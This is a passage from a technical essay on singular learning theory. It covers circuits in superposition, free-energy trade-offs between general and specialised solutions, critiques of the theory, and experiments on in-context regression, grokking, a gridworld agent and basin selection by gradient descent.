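Each circuit has d² weights per layer and the network has D², so when z is small the circuits can have nearly as many weights in total as the network. With D = 1,000, d = 4 and z = 1, the formula gives 62,500 circuits, compared with 250 if the circuits shared no neurons. The number of features that a layer can store without computing anything grows exponentially with D.

Computation needs more room because noise feeds back into the active circuits. An active circuit leaks a little signal into the inactive circuits that share its neurons, and in the next layer the weights of those inactive circuits carry it back into the active ones. The noise depends on all T circuits, not only the z active ones, because inactive circuits still have weights even though their activations are zero. The construction blocks most of this noise by keeping neurons that serve only inactive circuits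 below their ReLU thresholds.

*Rotations in Superposition* tests this with weights set by hand. It packs 557 circuits of width 4 into a network of width 1,000. Each circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle at every layer if an on-off variable is 1. The construction copies each circuit neuron onto six network neurons, so about 13 circuits share each network neuron.

With one circuit active at a time, the average circuit did better than guessing the mean for four rotations, and all 557 circuits did so for two. With three active, at least one circuit failed on its first rotation. In the deeper layers, noise switched on neurons that should have been off, which let through more noise, and the errors grew faster than the theory predicted.

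A co-author commented that the theory works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004. For this network, that means 250 circuits, the same number that fit without sharing neurons. If the same threshold applied to a network ten times as wide, 25,000 circuits would fit, compared with 2,500 on separate neurons. Other designs may do better. A commenter on *Ping pong computation in superposition* describes its construction as noise-free and based on a different principle.

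### Modules without their own neurons

In a network like this, no set of neurons belongs to only one circuit. If circuits also share weights, a change that is harmless to one circuit may damage several others. There may then be few free directions for modularity or reuse to add to.

But a module need not be a set of neurons. In the construction from *Circuits in Superposition 2*, each weight matrix after the first layer is a sum with one term for each circuit:

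W = Σ_t E_t w_t U_t

Here w_t is the small weight matrix of circuit t, U_t reads the circuit's inputs from the shared neurons, and E_t writes its results back. Adding E_t v U_t to W makes the same change inside the large network as adding v to w_t makes in the small circuit. This alters many weights at once, but it is a single direction in parameter space. If adding v to w_t leaves the circuit's outputs unchanged, then moving W in this direction leaves the large network's outputs unchanged too, apart from any leakage into other circuits. The circuits are then separate modules in parameter space even though they share neurons.

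Circuits also share weights much less than they share neurons. A rotation circuit occupies 24 network neurons in each layer, so it uses at most 24 × 24 = 576 of the weights between two layers. Summed over all 557 circuits, that is at most 320,832 uses in a matrix of a million weights. On average, each neuron is part of 13 circuits, while each weight is part of at most about 0.32. Weight sharing becomes common only when there are many more circuits or each circuit spreads over more neurons.

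*Circuits in Superposition 2* argues that when a network computes in superposition over several layers, each circuit probably has to use a small fraction of the neurons, because every connection that lets signal through also lets noise through. One of its authors trained toy networks with one computational layer and found that the circuits connected sparsely to the neurons only when she added noise to the inputs to imitate a deeper network. She describes this evidence as very preliminary.

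An older experiment also suggests that networks can share weights and stay separable. In *Superposition of many models into one*, Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019) stored many models in one set of parameters and retrieved them individually. Each model could be trained for thousands of steps without significantly interfering with the others.

*Spectral Superposition* (2026), a theory of feature geometry, argues that features interfere only when they share a subspace of activation space. Features in one subspace can therefore overlap with each other without disturbing features in separate subspaces.

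### When small leaks matter

At a finite loss scale, a small enough leak doesn't remove a free direction. Suppose that moving one unit along a free direction of circuit A changes the output of circuit B by 0.1 on one input in 10,000. This raises the behavioural loss by 0.01/10,000, or 10⁻⁶. At a loss scale of ε = 10⁻⁴, the direction still counts as free over that distance.

But if the same movement disturbs 1,000 circuits in this way, the loss rises by 10⁻³, and A can move only about a third of a unit before the loss reaches ε. Applying the link-strength rule to one pair of circuits at a time would miss this combined effect. As ε approaches zero, even a single leak can turn a free direction into a full effective parameter.

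Leaks that reach the same output can add up faster if their signs agree. A hundred leaks of equal size typically give a total ten times as large as a single leak if their signs are random, but a hundred times as large if their signs all agree. *Circuits in Superposition 2* notes that circuits doing similar things can reuse some machinery, but that their errors may then add systematically. The circuits that could gain most from reuse may therefore also interfere with each other the most.

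The thresholds that suppress noise can also create free directions. In the rotation circuits, the on-off variable passes through a step that turns values below 0.25 into 0 and values above 0.75 into 1. If an unrelated yes-or-no feature reaches this variable through a stray weight u, every u between −0.25 and 0.25 gives the same output, so u counts as zero parameters. It would count as one without the step, because any change in u would then change the output.

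In linear networks, the weights between modules had to stay at zero, which cancelled all the advantage of modularity. Steps like this one could recover some of that advantage. If a hundred stray weights reach the same variable and at most five of their features are on at once, all hundred can vary between −0.05 and 0.05 without any effect, so they add nothing to λ. The narrow range still reduces the basin's volume.

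There is weak evidence of similar error correction in a real model. Hänni and colleagues cite follow-up work that found plateaus around GPT-2 Small's activation vectors, where small changes to the activations hardly affected the outputs. The plateaus suggest some tolerance to small weight changes too, but they don't measure how many independent weight changes the model can tolerate, which λ depends on.

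### Looking for circuits in language models

Researchers know the circuits in the hand-built networks but have to find those in a trained model. The Local Interaction Basis is a method for finding new axes in each layer's activations. It had little success on language models, where there may be more features than available axes.

Parameter decomposition instead writes the weights as a sum of components that should correspond to separate mechanisms, much like the sum over circuits above. In *Rotations in Superposition*, Bushnaq describes "very early results" from decomposing models like GPT-2 Small. Layers seemed rarely to have even as many rank-one pieces as neurons. A rank-one piece reads from a single direction and writes to a single direction. He doubts that any current model comes close to the theoretical limit of about one circuit per weight, though he guesses that much wider models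 have more circuits relative to their number of neurons.

If this holds up, the challenge from superposition is weaker, because there would be too few circuits for every weight to serve many unrelated ones. But this would not mean that many weights are idle. In each layer of GPT-2 Small, the matrix that feeds the 3,072 MLP neurons has 768 × 3,072 weights, about 2.4 million. Any matrix of this size can be written as a sum of at most 768 rank-one pieces, so a layer could have fewer pieces than neurons and still have no free directions.

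*Rotations in Superposition* also offers a speculative explanation, based on work at a very early stage, of how a model can store so many facts with so few circuits. Take the facts that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that the capital of France is Paris. A model could store these as two independent look-ups, or it could use one set of neurons for every look-up that ends in "Paris". The second option reuses the same neurons across facts, so each fact adds only what the model needs to recognise the question.

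### Compression as a test

Vendrov objected, in the comments on johnswentworth's post, that large models compress far less than they should if many of their parameters were free. But even the factor of about two that he reported requires half of the parameters to be free and removable. A tenfold compression would require 90 per cent, and a hundredfold compression 99 per cent. If half of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters were free, its basin at ε = 10⁻⁶ would be 10 to the power of 262 billion times as large as if none were, ignoring constants.

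Under superposition, free directions can also fail to line up with individual parameters, as Bushnaq suggested in his reply. In the rotation network, changing one circuit weight means changing 36 network weights together, because the construction spreads the input neuron and the output neuron over six network neurons each. Even if that combined change is free, deleting one of the 36 weights alone can still damage the circuit or another that uses the same weight.

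Someone who knows the rotation network's circuits could compress it greatly. Storing the 557 circuits separately takes 557 × 16 = 8,912 weights per layer, less than 1 per cent of the network's million, so a method that does this could shrink the network a hundredfold. But the separate circuits need 2,228 neurons, more than twice as many as the network has, so a method that produces a narrower dense network would have to pack the circuits even more tightly than they are now.

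Tighter packing increases the noise. *Circuits in Superposition 2* estimates that the typical error in an active circuit after the first layer is proportional to d√(zT)/D. Halving the number of weights in a dense layer reduces its width D by a factor of √2, which raises the error by about 41 per cent. Once the errors are large enough to switch on neurons that should be off, performance can collapse. A large model could therefore have many free directions and still be hard to distil into a smaller one, because it needs the width to keep its circuits from interfering with one another.

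## Trading loss against degeneracy as data grows

At equal loss, a Bayesian learner prefers the solution with fewer effective parameters. But a planner with a goal slot may have a different loss from a set of task-specific circuits. To compare them, we need to know how much lower the loss must be to offset one more effective parameter, which depends on the amount of data.

### The free energy formula

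Let the loss be the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to a data point, in nats. With a prior π(θ) and an average loss L_n(θ) on n data points, the free energy, or negative logarithm of the total weight that Bayesian learning leaves, is

F_n = −log ∫ e^(−nL_n(θ)) π(θ) dθ

The best solution θ₀ contributes a factor of e^(−nL_n(θ₀)), which we can take out of the integral. What remains is the integral of e^(−n × excess loss). Suppose for now that the excess loss on the data equals its expected value t. By the volume formula, the prior volume with excess loss below t is about c · t^λ · (log 1/t)^(m−1). Differentiating this and substituting s = nt gives

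remaining integral ≈ cλ n^(−λ) ∫ s^(λ−1) e^(−s) (log n − log s)^(m−1) ds

The factor e^(−s) keeps s moderate, so log s is negligible beside log n. The integral is then a constant times n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1).

Real data add noise to the excess loss. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, writes the total excess over n points as s − √s · ξ, where ξ is a random quantity that doesn't grow with n. The hard part of his proof is that ξ stays well defined where free directions cross. He changes coordinates so that the expected excess loss becomes a product of even powers, as in w₁²w₂⁴. The noise then affects only the constant, and taking the negative logarithm gives

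F_n = nL_n(θ₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + bounded term

The term nL_n(θ₀) is the total loss of the best solution on the data, and λ log n is the penalty for having to locate that solution precisely enough among its neighbours. When free directions cross, the multiplicity m can exceed 1, which lowers the sum slightly. This reduction hardly grows with n, because log log n is 2.6 for a million data points and 3.3 for a trillion. The bounded term contains the constant c, the prior and the noise, and need not be small.

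Chen and colleagues apply the formula separately to each region of parameter space and add the region's share of the prior to the bounded term. The region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior weight.

### The crossover between two solutions

Let solution A be simpler and solution B more accurate. Write ΔL for A's extra loss and Δλ for B's extra learning coefficient. Without the last two terms of the formula,

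F_A − F_B ≈ nΔL − Δλ log n

The two solutions have equal weight when

n / log n = Δλ / ΔL

With ΔL = 0.001 and Δλ = 50, the ratio Δλ/ΔL is 50,000 and the crossover is at about 670,000 data points. At 100,000 data points, A has about 10²⁰⁷ times the weight of B. At 10 million, B has about 10³⁹⁹³ times the weight of A. The switch is abrupt, with the odds going from 100 to 1 in favor of A to 100 to 1 in favor of B within about 10,000 data points.

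As data grows, the posterior may skip solutions of intermediate complexity. In the AXRP interview, Murfet describes a landscape with minima at several heights, where the loss is a sum of eight squares near the highest, nine near the next and ten near the lowest. If their losses are 0.02, 0.015 and 0, the ten-square solution overtakes the eight-square one at about 280 data points, while the nine-square solution would need about 650 to overtake it. The posterior therefore moves from eight squares directly to ten. Similarly, it could favor separate circuits for different tasks on little data and full sharing on more, without ever favoring partial sharing.

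The more accurate solution, B, predicts better long before it dominates. Watanabe proves that the expected loss of Bayesian prediction on a new data point is about L + λ/n. This is lower within B's region than within A's once n exceeds Δλ/ΔL, which is 50,000 in the example. Bayesian learning still favours A up to n = 670,000, because the free energy adds up the losses of all predictions since the first data point, and B's better later predictions must first offset its poor early ones.

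### Three cases for a general solution

Suppose first that a general solution and a specialised one have equal loss. The one with the lower λ is eventually favoured as data grows, but the bounded term can delay this. If that term favours the other solution by 500 nats, a Δλ of 50 overcomes it at about 22,000 data points. A Δλ of ½, equivalent to one effective parameter, would need e¹⁰⁰⁰ data points.

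This result needs a stronger assumption than equal expected loss. If two solutions make different predictions, their total losses on any particular data set will differ by chance, typically by an amount that grows like √n, which is faster than Δλ log n. Watanabe rules this out by assuming that all the best parameter settings make the same predictions. A planner and a set of circuits meet that condition if they give identical outputs on every input the training distribution can produce.

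A general solution may instead be simpler but less accurate, because its one mechanism is a compromise between tasks. In the earlier example with ten tasks and small connectors, the shared subroutine had λ = 1,000 and the private copies had λ = 5,000. If sharing raises the loss by 0.001, the shared version is favored up to about 72 million data points, and the private copies are favored after that. If sharing raises the loss by 0.0001, the switch happens at about 820 million.

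With large connectors, the shared version had λ = 5,250, making it the more complex of the two. Suppose that one example in 1,000 needs a combination of tasks that the separate circuits have no mechanism for, and that the shared, general solution saves one nat on each such example. Its average loss is then 0.001 nats lower. The separate circuits are preferred up to about 3.8 million data points. Beyond that, the general solution is preferred because its greater accuracy outweighs its lower degeneracy.

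Any fixed loss advantage eventually outweighs a difference in degeneracy, because nΔL grows faster than Δλ log n. In the limit, degeneracy only decides between solutions with equal loss. At a finite n, one effective parameter is worth (log n)/(2n) nats of loss per data point. If we count each of a trillion training tokens as a data point, the 8,000 effective parameters saved by sharing are worth about 0.0000001 nats per token. A billion effective parameters would be worth about 0.014 nats per token. Degeneracy could therefore favor general-purpose search only if the losses were nearly equal or if search saved an enormous number of effective parameters.

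### Limits of the formula

The bounded term can determine which solution wins at any realistic n, because small differences in basin width add up over many directions. If A's basin were 1 per cent wider in each of 50,000 directions, the crossover would move from 670,000 to 1.2 million. If B had that advantage instead, it would win at every n. Chen and colleagues write that it may not be possible to tell from theory alone whether the formula is valid at a given n, although in their toy network a switch occurred close to where the formula predicted.

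The advantage of degenerate solutions also depends on the prior. Watanabe notes that Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice that doesn't depend on the model's parametrisation, is zero at singularities. With this prior, λ is at least half the number of parameters, so degenerate solutions lose their advantage.

The theorem also assumes independent data points, but the tokens in a document depend on one another. Whole documents are closer to independent, but changing the unit changes the estimate. If each document has 1,000 tokens, a gap of 0.001 per token is a gap of 1 per document. With Δλ = 50, the crossover is then at about 280 documents, or 280,000 tokens, instead of 670,000. The posterior can't depend on the choice of unit. The estimates differ because counting in documents moves 50 × log 1,000, or about 345 nats, into the bounded term, which both estimates leave out.

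Researchers usually measure the loss of a network that has not reached a minimum. With a million data points, an excess loss of 0.001 adds 1,000 nats to the network's estimated free energy, while a Δλ of 50 changes it by only 691 nats. Using the behavioural loss doesn't remove this error, because we can't tell from it how low the ordinary loss would have gone.

Nearly free directions cause a further problem, because their exponent depends on the loss scale, which here is about 1/n. For the earlier loss c²w² + w⁴ with c = 0.01, the penalty for w grows like ¼ log n up to about 100 million data points and like ½ log n after that. The forum post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (SLT stands for singular learning theory) extends this objection. It accepts the formula for a fixed network as n grows, but argues that in the worst case n must be exponentially large in some power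 of the number of parameters for it to hold. The formula also assumes that free directions are exactly free, but almost any small change to the loss would leave only those that come from the architecture.

The post describes two cases where it says the formula fails. In one analysis of modular addition, each neuron contributes a roughly fixed amount to the free energy, and no basin around a single solution determines the total. The other case is a two-layer linear network that has to reproduce a matrix taken from a trained model. The i-th singular value of such a matrix, which measures the strength of one of its independent directions, falls off roughly as i^(−α), with α between 0.3 and 0.5. At α = 0.4, the first singular value is only about 16 times the thousandth, so there is no natural cutoff beyond which directions can be treated as free. The post reports that in this case the formula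 fails to predict even how the free energy scales with n, but it omits much of the mathematics.

### Criticism of the formula as an account of generalisation

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse accepts the theory's theorems but disputes that they explain why neural networks generalize. Networks can fit random labels, yet on real data they tend to find functions that also work on new examples. Skalse argues that a low λ explains this only if low-λ solutions compute simple functions, which the theory doesn't establish.

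His counterexample is a model that learns polynomials of degree four:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Both f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ fit the training data, which is the single point (1, 1). Skalse says that x⁴ has the lower λ because more parameters can vary without changing the function, so the model is biased toward the less plausible answer.

The example doesn't quite work as stated. With that single data point, every exact fit has λ = ½. If we use the behavioural loss on enough inputs to fix all five coefficients, each coefficient contributes ½ to λ, whether its product is held at 0 or at 1. Both functions then have λ = 2.5 and differ only in multiplicity, which is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant. x⁴ still has an advantage, but it is only 4 log log n, or about 10 nats at a million data points.

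A small change repairs the example. If the coefficients are θ₁, θ₂², θ₃³, θ₄⁴ and θ₅⁵, then λ is about 1.14 for x⁴ and 1.54 for the constant. So Skalse is still right that the more complicated function can have the lower λ, as in the earlier lookup-table model. He agrees that the example is artificial and thinks low λ probably does go with simplicity in neural networks. But he argues that the explanation then comes from this extra assumption, and the theory adds little.

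Skalse also calls the theory's generalisation result a "Bayesian sleight of hand", because it guarantees good predictions only relative to the prior built into the model. He adds that classical learning theory already guarantees that a well-behaved learner generalises with unlimited data, and that the puzzle is why networks generalise on limited data.

Foré objected in *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* that λ does depend on how parameters map to functions, and on the prior and the true distribution. He argued that the λ/n law is a satisfying statement about generalisation, but in Bayesian learning rather than the usual training of deep networks. His first point answers the criticism that the theory ignores the parametrisation, but it doesn't explain why the parametrisation of neural networks should suit real problems.

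Murfet replied that the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data points can generalise at all. He agreed that it doesn't explain why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data, but maintained that it reduces this question to why networks have low learning coefficients on such data. Skalse accepted that this reduction is relevant and non-trivial. His own explanation is that networks map most of their parameter space to simple functions. Another commenter replied that any simply described model gives little prior weight to complicated functions, so Skalse's explanation doesn't single out neural networks either.

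Even where the λ/n law holds, it applies only to new data from the training distribution. A planner and a set of circuits that agree on every training input may behave very differently when the goal slot holds a goal absent from training. Neither λ nor the free energy depends on how they behave with such goals.

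## Experiments in which general and specialised solutions compete

A network trained on a limited set of tasks can learn each task separately or learn a rule that also covers tasks outside the set. If both solutions do well in training, a test on new tasks shows which one the network has learned. Researchers can also use these experiments to compare λ and the loss between the two solutions.

### In-context linear regression

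In the best-studied experiment, each task is a hidden list t of eight numbers. The network sees a sequence of 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a list of eight numbers and y is the weighted sum t·x plus noise. It has to predict each y from the current x and the earlier pairs. Its weights don't change while it reads a sequence, so it has to work out t from the examples. This is called in-context learning. In training, every t comes from a fixed set of M tasks.

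The general solution is ridge regression, which fits t to the earlier pairs by least squares, with a pull towards zero. It works for any t. The specialised solution stores the M training tasks and averages them, giving each task a weight proportional to

e^(−(squared error of the task on the earlier pairs) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. For example, suppose t is a single number, the training tasks are +1 and −1, and σ² is 0.125. After one pair with x = 1 and y = 0.5, ridge regression estimates t as 0.5/1.125, or 0.44. The memorising solution estimates it as 0.999, because +1 fits the pair much better than −1 and no other values are possible.

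The memorising solution has the lowest possible expected loss on the training tasks. Its advantage over ridge regression never disappears, but it shrinks as the number of training tasks, M, grows, because a large set of random tasks nearly covers all possible tasks. Raventós and colleagues (2023) nevertheless found a threshold in M above which fully trained transformers behaved like ridge regression.

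Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters on each of 24 versions of this problem. The number of tasks, M, ranged from 1 to 32,768 and was unlimited in one version. Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended up close to the memorising solution, those trained on 182 or 256 ended up between the two solutions, and those trained on 362 or more ended up close to ridge regression.

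In networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks, loss on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as the networks specialised. The rise began at step 2,570 with 16 tasks and at step 14,700 with 128. The networks therefore learned the general solution first, then replaced it with one that did better on the training tasks and worse on all others.

Carroll and colleagues explain this with the crossover between a simpler solution and a more accurate one, treating training time as if it were the number of data points. They expect three cases:

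| Number of tasks | λ of memorising, compared with ridge | Loss of memorising, compared with ridge | Expected course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Lower | Much lower | Straight to memorising |
| Intermediate | Higher | Lower | Towards ridge, then to memorising |
| High | Much higher | Slightly lower | To ridge, with no switch before training ends |

With a single task, the memorising solution can ignore the earlier pairs and multiply x by eight stored numbers, which is much simpler than solving a least-squares problem. With 128 tasks, it has to store 1,024 numbers and compare each task with the data, while ridge regression stays the same for any number of tasks M.

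The LLC estimates broadly fit this account. For networks that memorised, the LLC rose with the number of tasks, M, and passed the value for ridge regression at about the M where the detour began. So the general solution had a higher LLC and a higher loss than the memorising one when there were very few tasks, and a lower LLC but still a higher loss when there were more.

However, the LLC of the memorising networks unexpectedly levelled off above 32 tasks, which may mean that they only partly implemented the memorising solution. No network memorised above the threshold, so the claim that memorising has a much higher λ there is untested. The estimates also use a coarse loss scale. The estimator multiplies the average rise in loss by 30, so an LLC of 30 would mean that the sampled parameter settings had an average excess loss of 1, eight times the variance of the noise. By step 14,700 a network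 has seen about 15 million sequences, and a Bayesian learner with that much data would be sensitive to far smaller differences in loss.

The threshold conflicts with the Bayesian account, which predicts that the more accurate solution eventually wins at every finite M. Carroll and colleagues reach no firm conclusion about why. They suggest that the networks may have lacked the capacity to memorise so many tasks, been trained too briefly or lost their ability to change, or that SGD may differ from Bayesian learning. Smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds, so capacity may play some part.

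### Urns, regression and classification

Networks also pass temporarily through the general solution in other tasks. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025, *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*) trained transformers on linear regression, on classifying items from labelled examples, and on predicting the type of the next ball drawn from an urn, given the previous draws. In the urn task, the memorising solution works out which of the D training urns the balls probably came from. The general solution adds one to the count of each type and uses the resulting proportions as its prediction. With eight types, if three of the first four balls are red, it gives the next ball a probability of (3 + 1)/(4 + 8), or one third, of being red.

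In all three settings, increasing the number of training tasks, D, moved the networks from memorising to the general solution. At intermediate D, longer training moved them back to memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues describe the network's output as an average of the two solutions' predictions, with weights that depend on each solution's loss and complexity. Their model has only three free parameters and predicts the networks' outputs almost perfectly, including under conditions they did not use to fit it.

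The model also predicts, and the experiments confirmed, that the time before the networks return to memorising grows faster than linearly with D. We would expect the same from the crossover formula. If doubling the number of tasks doubles the extra λ of memorising and halves its advantage in loss, n/log n at the crossover increases fourfold.

The number of steps to the turning point grew more slowly than this in the regression experiment of Carroll and colleagues, increasing less than sixfold with eight times as many tasks. But the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, was still rising in proportion to the step number, so the sum of the learning rates up to the turning point grew about 33-fold. The turning point is also only when the network does best on new tasks, and the network may take much longer to finish memorising.

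In Wurgaft and colleagues' account, the general solution is simpler than the specialised one but has a higher loss on the training tasks. Their model predicts the network's behaviour without using its weights, so accurate predictions don't show that λ is the right measure of complexity. Any measure that rises with the number of stored tasks might give similar predictions.

### Grokking

In grokking the order is reversed. The network memorises first and generalises much later, when its training loss is already close to zero. The standard example is addition modulo a prime p, where the network trains on some of the p² sums in the complete table.

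A rough count suggests that the general solution should have the lower λ. A lookup table has to store an answer for each training example, so its size grows like p². A rule for addition can represent each of the p numbers in a suitable form and apply the same operation to every pair, so its size need only grow like p. For small p, the lookup table could still be simpler.

Measurements from 2023 agree with this count. The LLC grew linearly with p in networks that had learned modular addition, and roughly like p² in networks trained on random tables, which they could only memorise. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* took the linear result as the starting point for its own scaling tests. Because addition and a random table are different tasks, it is more direct to compare the memorising and general stages of a network learning addition.

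Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with p = 53 in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons that square their inputs, using 40 per cent of the 2,809 sums. Averaged over 100 runs, the LLC rose to a peak while the networks were memorising and fell as their accuracy on the remaining sums increased. The general solution therefore had a lower estimated λ than the memorising solution at nearly the same training loss, and a lower loss on new sums. At higher learning rates, the peaks were lower and the delay before the networks generalised was shorter.

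After the networks reached near-perfect accuracy, their LLC kept falling while the trace of the Hessian, which measures the total curvature of the loss, began to rise. The LLC is the exponent in the formula for basin volume, so its fall favoured a larger basin, but the constant factor may have been shrinking and partly offsetting this.

When Cullen and colleagues changed the sampling settings for one trained network, the estimated LLC varied by orders of magnitude, so they kept the settings fixed and relied only on comparisons between estimates. They also trained the networks with weight decay, so pressure towards small weights, as well as towards low λ, could have driven the switch. They say that λ indicates which basin Bayesian learning favours, but that the dynamics of training determine when the network moves there.

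#### A formula that ranks the solutions differently

Cullen and colleagues also derive λ for these networks mathematically. Each of the K hidden neurons has 2p incoming weights and p outgoing ones. Rescaling the two sets against each other leaves the output unchanged, as with ReLU neurons, so each neuron has 3p − 1 effective parameters. If the neurons are in general position and too few to represent every quadratic function, then

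λ = ½ K(3p − 1)

They use this value for the general solution. For the memorising solution, they treat the incoming weights as frozen at their random starting values and count only the outgoing ones, which puts λ between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK.

With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formula for the general solution gives a λ of 80,896, while the upper limit for memorising is 27,136, which is the opposite of the measured order. The two values are not comparable, because the memorising calculation freezes two thirds of the weights and the general one leaves them all free. A memorising network in general position with all its weights free would have the same λ as the general solution.

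Cullen and colleagues allow that λ may be lower if the trained network effectively uses fewer distinct neurons. By their formula, λ for the general solution would fall below the upper limit for memorising if the network used at most 343 of its 1,024 neurons. But the unused neurons can add effective parameters, as in the earlier example of spare copies of a subroutine. The measured LLC of the final networks also rose in proportion to their width, although networks of every width generalised. This suggests that the wider networks did not converge to a small solution that left the other neurons idle.

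Another problem with using the formula for this task is that it assumes data that can distinguish any two quadratic functions. Modular addition has only 2,809 inputs with 53 outputs each, or 148,877 output values, of which about 60,000 are in the training set. The formula gives 161,792 effective parameters, more than the outputs could fix at a solution in general position. It also omits a free direction, since adding a constant to all of a neuron's weights from the first number and subtracting it from all its weights from the second leaves the neuron's input unchanged. The evidence that the general solution has a lower λ therefore comes from the measurements and the rough count, not from the closed formulas.

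#### Transition times and a counterexample

If differences in free energy drive grokking, they might also predict how long it takes. In chemistry, the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on an energy. By analogy, *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* tests the hypothesis that the logarithm of the time between memorising and generalising changes linearly with the difference in free energy between the two solutions. Of the 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53 for this test, 168 grokked.

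A straight line fitted to the results had a consistently negative slope but explained little of the variation. The paper counts this as support, although its formula, as written, gives a positive slope when the effective temperature is positive. The chemical law also depends on the height of the barrier between two states, which can be high or low regardless of how much the states differ. The paper leaves measuring these barriers to future work. A second test, with 60 small superposition networks, was inconclusive because the sign of the slope depended on the method used to detect transitions.

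The paper reports an exception to the usual pattern in a footnote. A wide ReLU network that memorised a wave-shaped function had a lower LLC than a general solution that represented the function as a weighted sum of standard waves. The memorising network had more weights, but it had so many free directions that it was still the more degenerate of the two. The two solutions had different architectures, so they could not have competed in Bayesian learning within one network. The paper gives no numbers for this result.

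### A reinforcement learning agent with a movable goal

The experiment closest to the question of search involves an agent that has to reach a goal. In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions and training adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses them, to increase its reward. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend the free energy formula to this setting. They replace the loss with the regret, which is the best possible average reward minus the average reward of the policy:

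G(θ) = R_max − R(θ)

A data point is now one episode, a complete run of the agent through its environment. After n episodes, the learner multiplies the weight of each policy by e^(−nβG_n), where G_n is the regret estimated from the episodes and β is a positive constant. Past episodes may come from older versions of the policy, so the estimate gives more weight to episodes that the policy being evaluated is more likely to produce. Under certain conditions, the free energy again contains a term λ log n, where λ measures how fast the volume of low-regret parameters shrinks.

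In the experiment, an agent moved on a grid towards a piece of cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and at a random location in the rest. At first, the agent learned to move up and left with equal probability. It then learned to head reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. Finally, it learned to go directly to the cheese wherever it was. Each time its strategy changed, regret fell sharply and the LLC rose sharply.

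The general policy therefore had the lower regret but the higher λ, the reverse of ridge regression in the intermediate range. An agent that heads for the corner needs little information about where the cheese is, while one that goes directly to the cheese must use its location to choose every move. Degeneracy favoured the corner-seeking policy, but the general policy prevailed because it earned more reward.

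How long the habit lasts should depend on how often it fails. If the cheese were at a random location in a third of the episodes instead of two thirds, and the habit lost the same amount of reward in each of those episodes, the difference in regret would halve and n/log n at the crossover would double. The scale of the rewards also matters. Rewards can have any unit, whereas the loss in ordinary Bayesian learning is a log-probability, which has a natural unit. Multiplying every reward by ten while keeping β fixed would bring the crossover forward by about a factor of ten. It is therefore easier to use the theory of Elliott and colleagues to predict the order of the policies than to predict how many episodes each one lasts.

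### Why generality and degeneracy come apart

In these experiments the general solution has the lower λ when its competitor stores many separate cases. Suppose a specialised solution needs s effective parameters for each of M cases, and a general one needs g in total. The general solution is more degenerate when

M > g/s

With g = 200 and s = 8, this happens above 25 cases. In the regression task, adding training tasks raises M while g stays the same. In modular addition, the number of cases grows as p² while the size of the rule grows only as p, so a large enough p favours the rule.

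The comparison changes if the specialised solution ignores cases instead of storing them. The agent that heads for the corner has one habit for all locations of the cheese, rather than a separate route for each. The habit works in some episodes and fails in others, so the agent saves parameters but gets less reward. An agent that stored a separate route for every location might have a higher λ than the one that goes directly to the cheese, but the agent in the experiment did not go through such a stage.

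A general-purpose search could compete with both kinds of specialised solution: separate circuits for thousands of goals, and a few habits that do well on the most common ones. Even if search has a lower λ than the thousands of circuits, it may not have a lower λ than the few habits.

None of these experiments shows that a network learned to search. Ridge regression accepts any linear task, much as a goal slot accepts any goal, but it is a fixed calculation that returns a prediction instead of a plan. The memorising solution in the regression task is closer to a search in that it scores a list of candidates against the data, but it is the specialised solution and its list is fixed. The published maps of the gridworld agent's moves show where it goes but not how it decides. On a grid without obstacles, it could reach any goal by comparing its position with the goal's, without considering alternative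 routes. Researchers have found signs of planning inside other trained networks, but the experiments described here do not measure λ for a planner.

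## Whether gradient descent favours larger basins

Bayesian learning weighs every region of parameter space, so the free energy formula can compare two distant solutions. Gradient descent starts at one random point and follows the slope, so it may never come near one of them. Suppose a model has a single parameter that starts at a random value between 0 and 4, and its loss has two equally deep valleys separated by a ridge at 3. At the relevant loss scale, the left valley is 0.01 wide and the right one is 0.1 wide. With a uniform prior, Bayesian learning gives the right valley about ten times as much weight as the left. Gradient descent ends in the left valley three times out of four, because three quarters of the starting points are left of the ridge. A solution can therefore have a small basin but a large catchment, the set of starting points from which training reaches it.

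The random batches in SGD add noise, which could in principle carry a network from one basin to another. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics adds the right noise to sample from the Bayesian posterior, but Scherlis and Belrose note that this sampling would take unrealistically long.

They also show that ordinary training departs from the posterior inside a single basin. With a loss of ½hw², gradient descent multiplies w by e^(−ht) over a training time t. At t = 5, the spread of w across many runs is about three million times narrower for h = 4 than for h = 1. In the posterior it would be only twice as narrow. Noise of equal strength in every direction would correct this, but SGD's noise is stronger in steeper directions. (In a free direction h is zero and w keeps its starting value, so the spread does match the posterior if the prior is the distribution of starting values.)

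### The volume hypothesis

Training might still reach basins roughly in proportion to their volume. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, proposed that networks generalise because good solutions fill more of parameter space than bad ones, a claim known as the volume hypothesis. They tested it with guess-and-check, which redraws all the weights at random until the network fits the training data. This method doesn't use gradients, so it finds solutions in proportion to their volume. On very simple tasks, the networks it found generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent.

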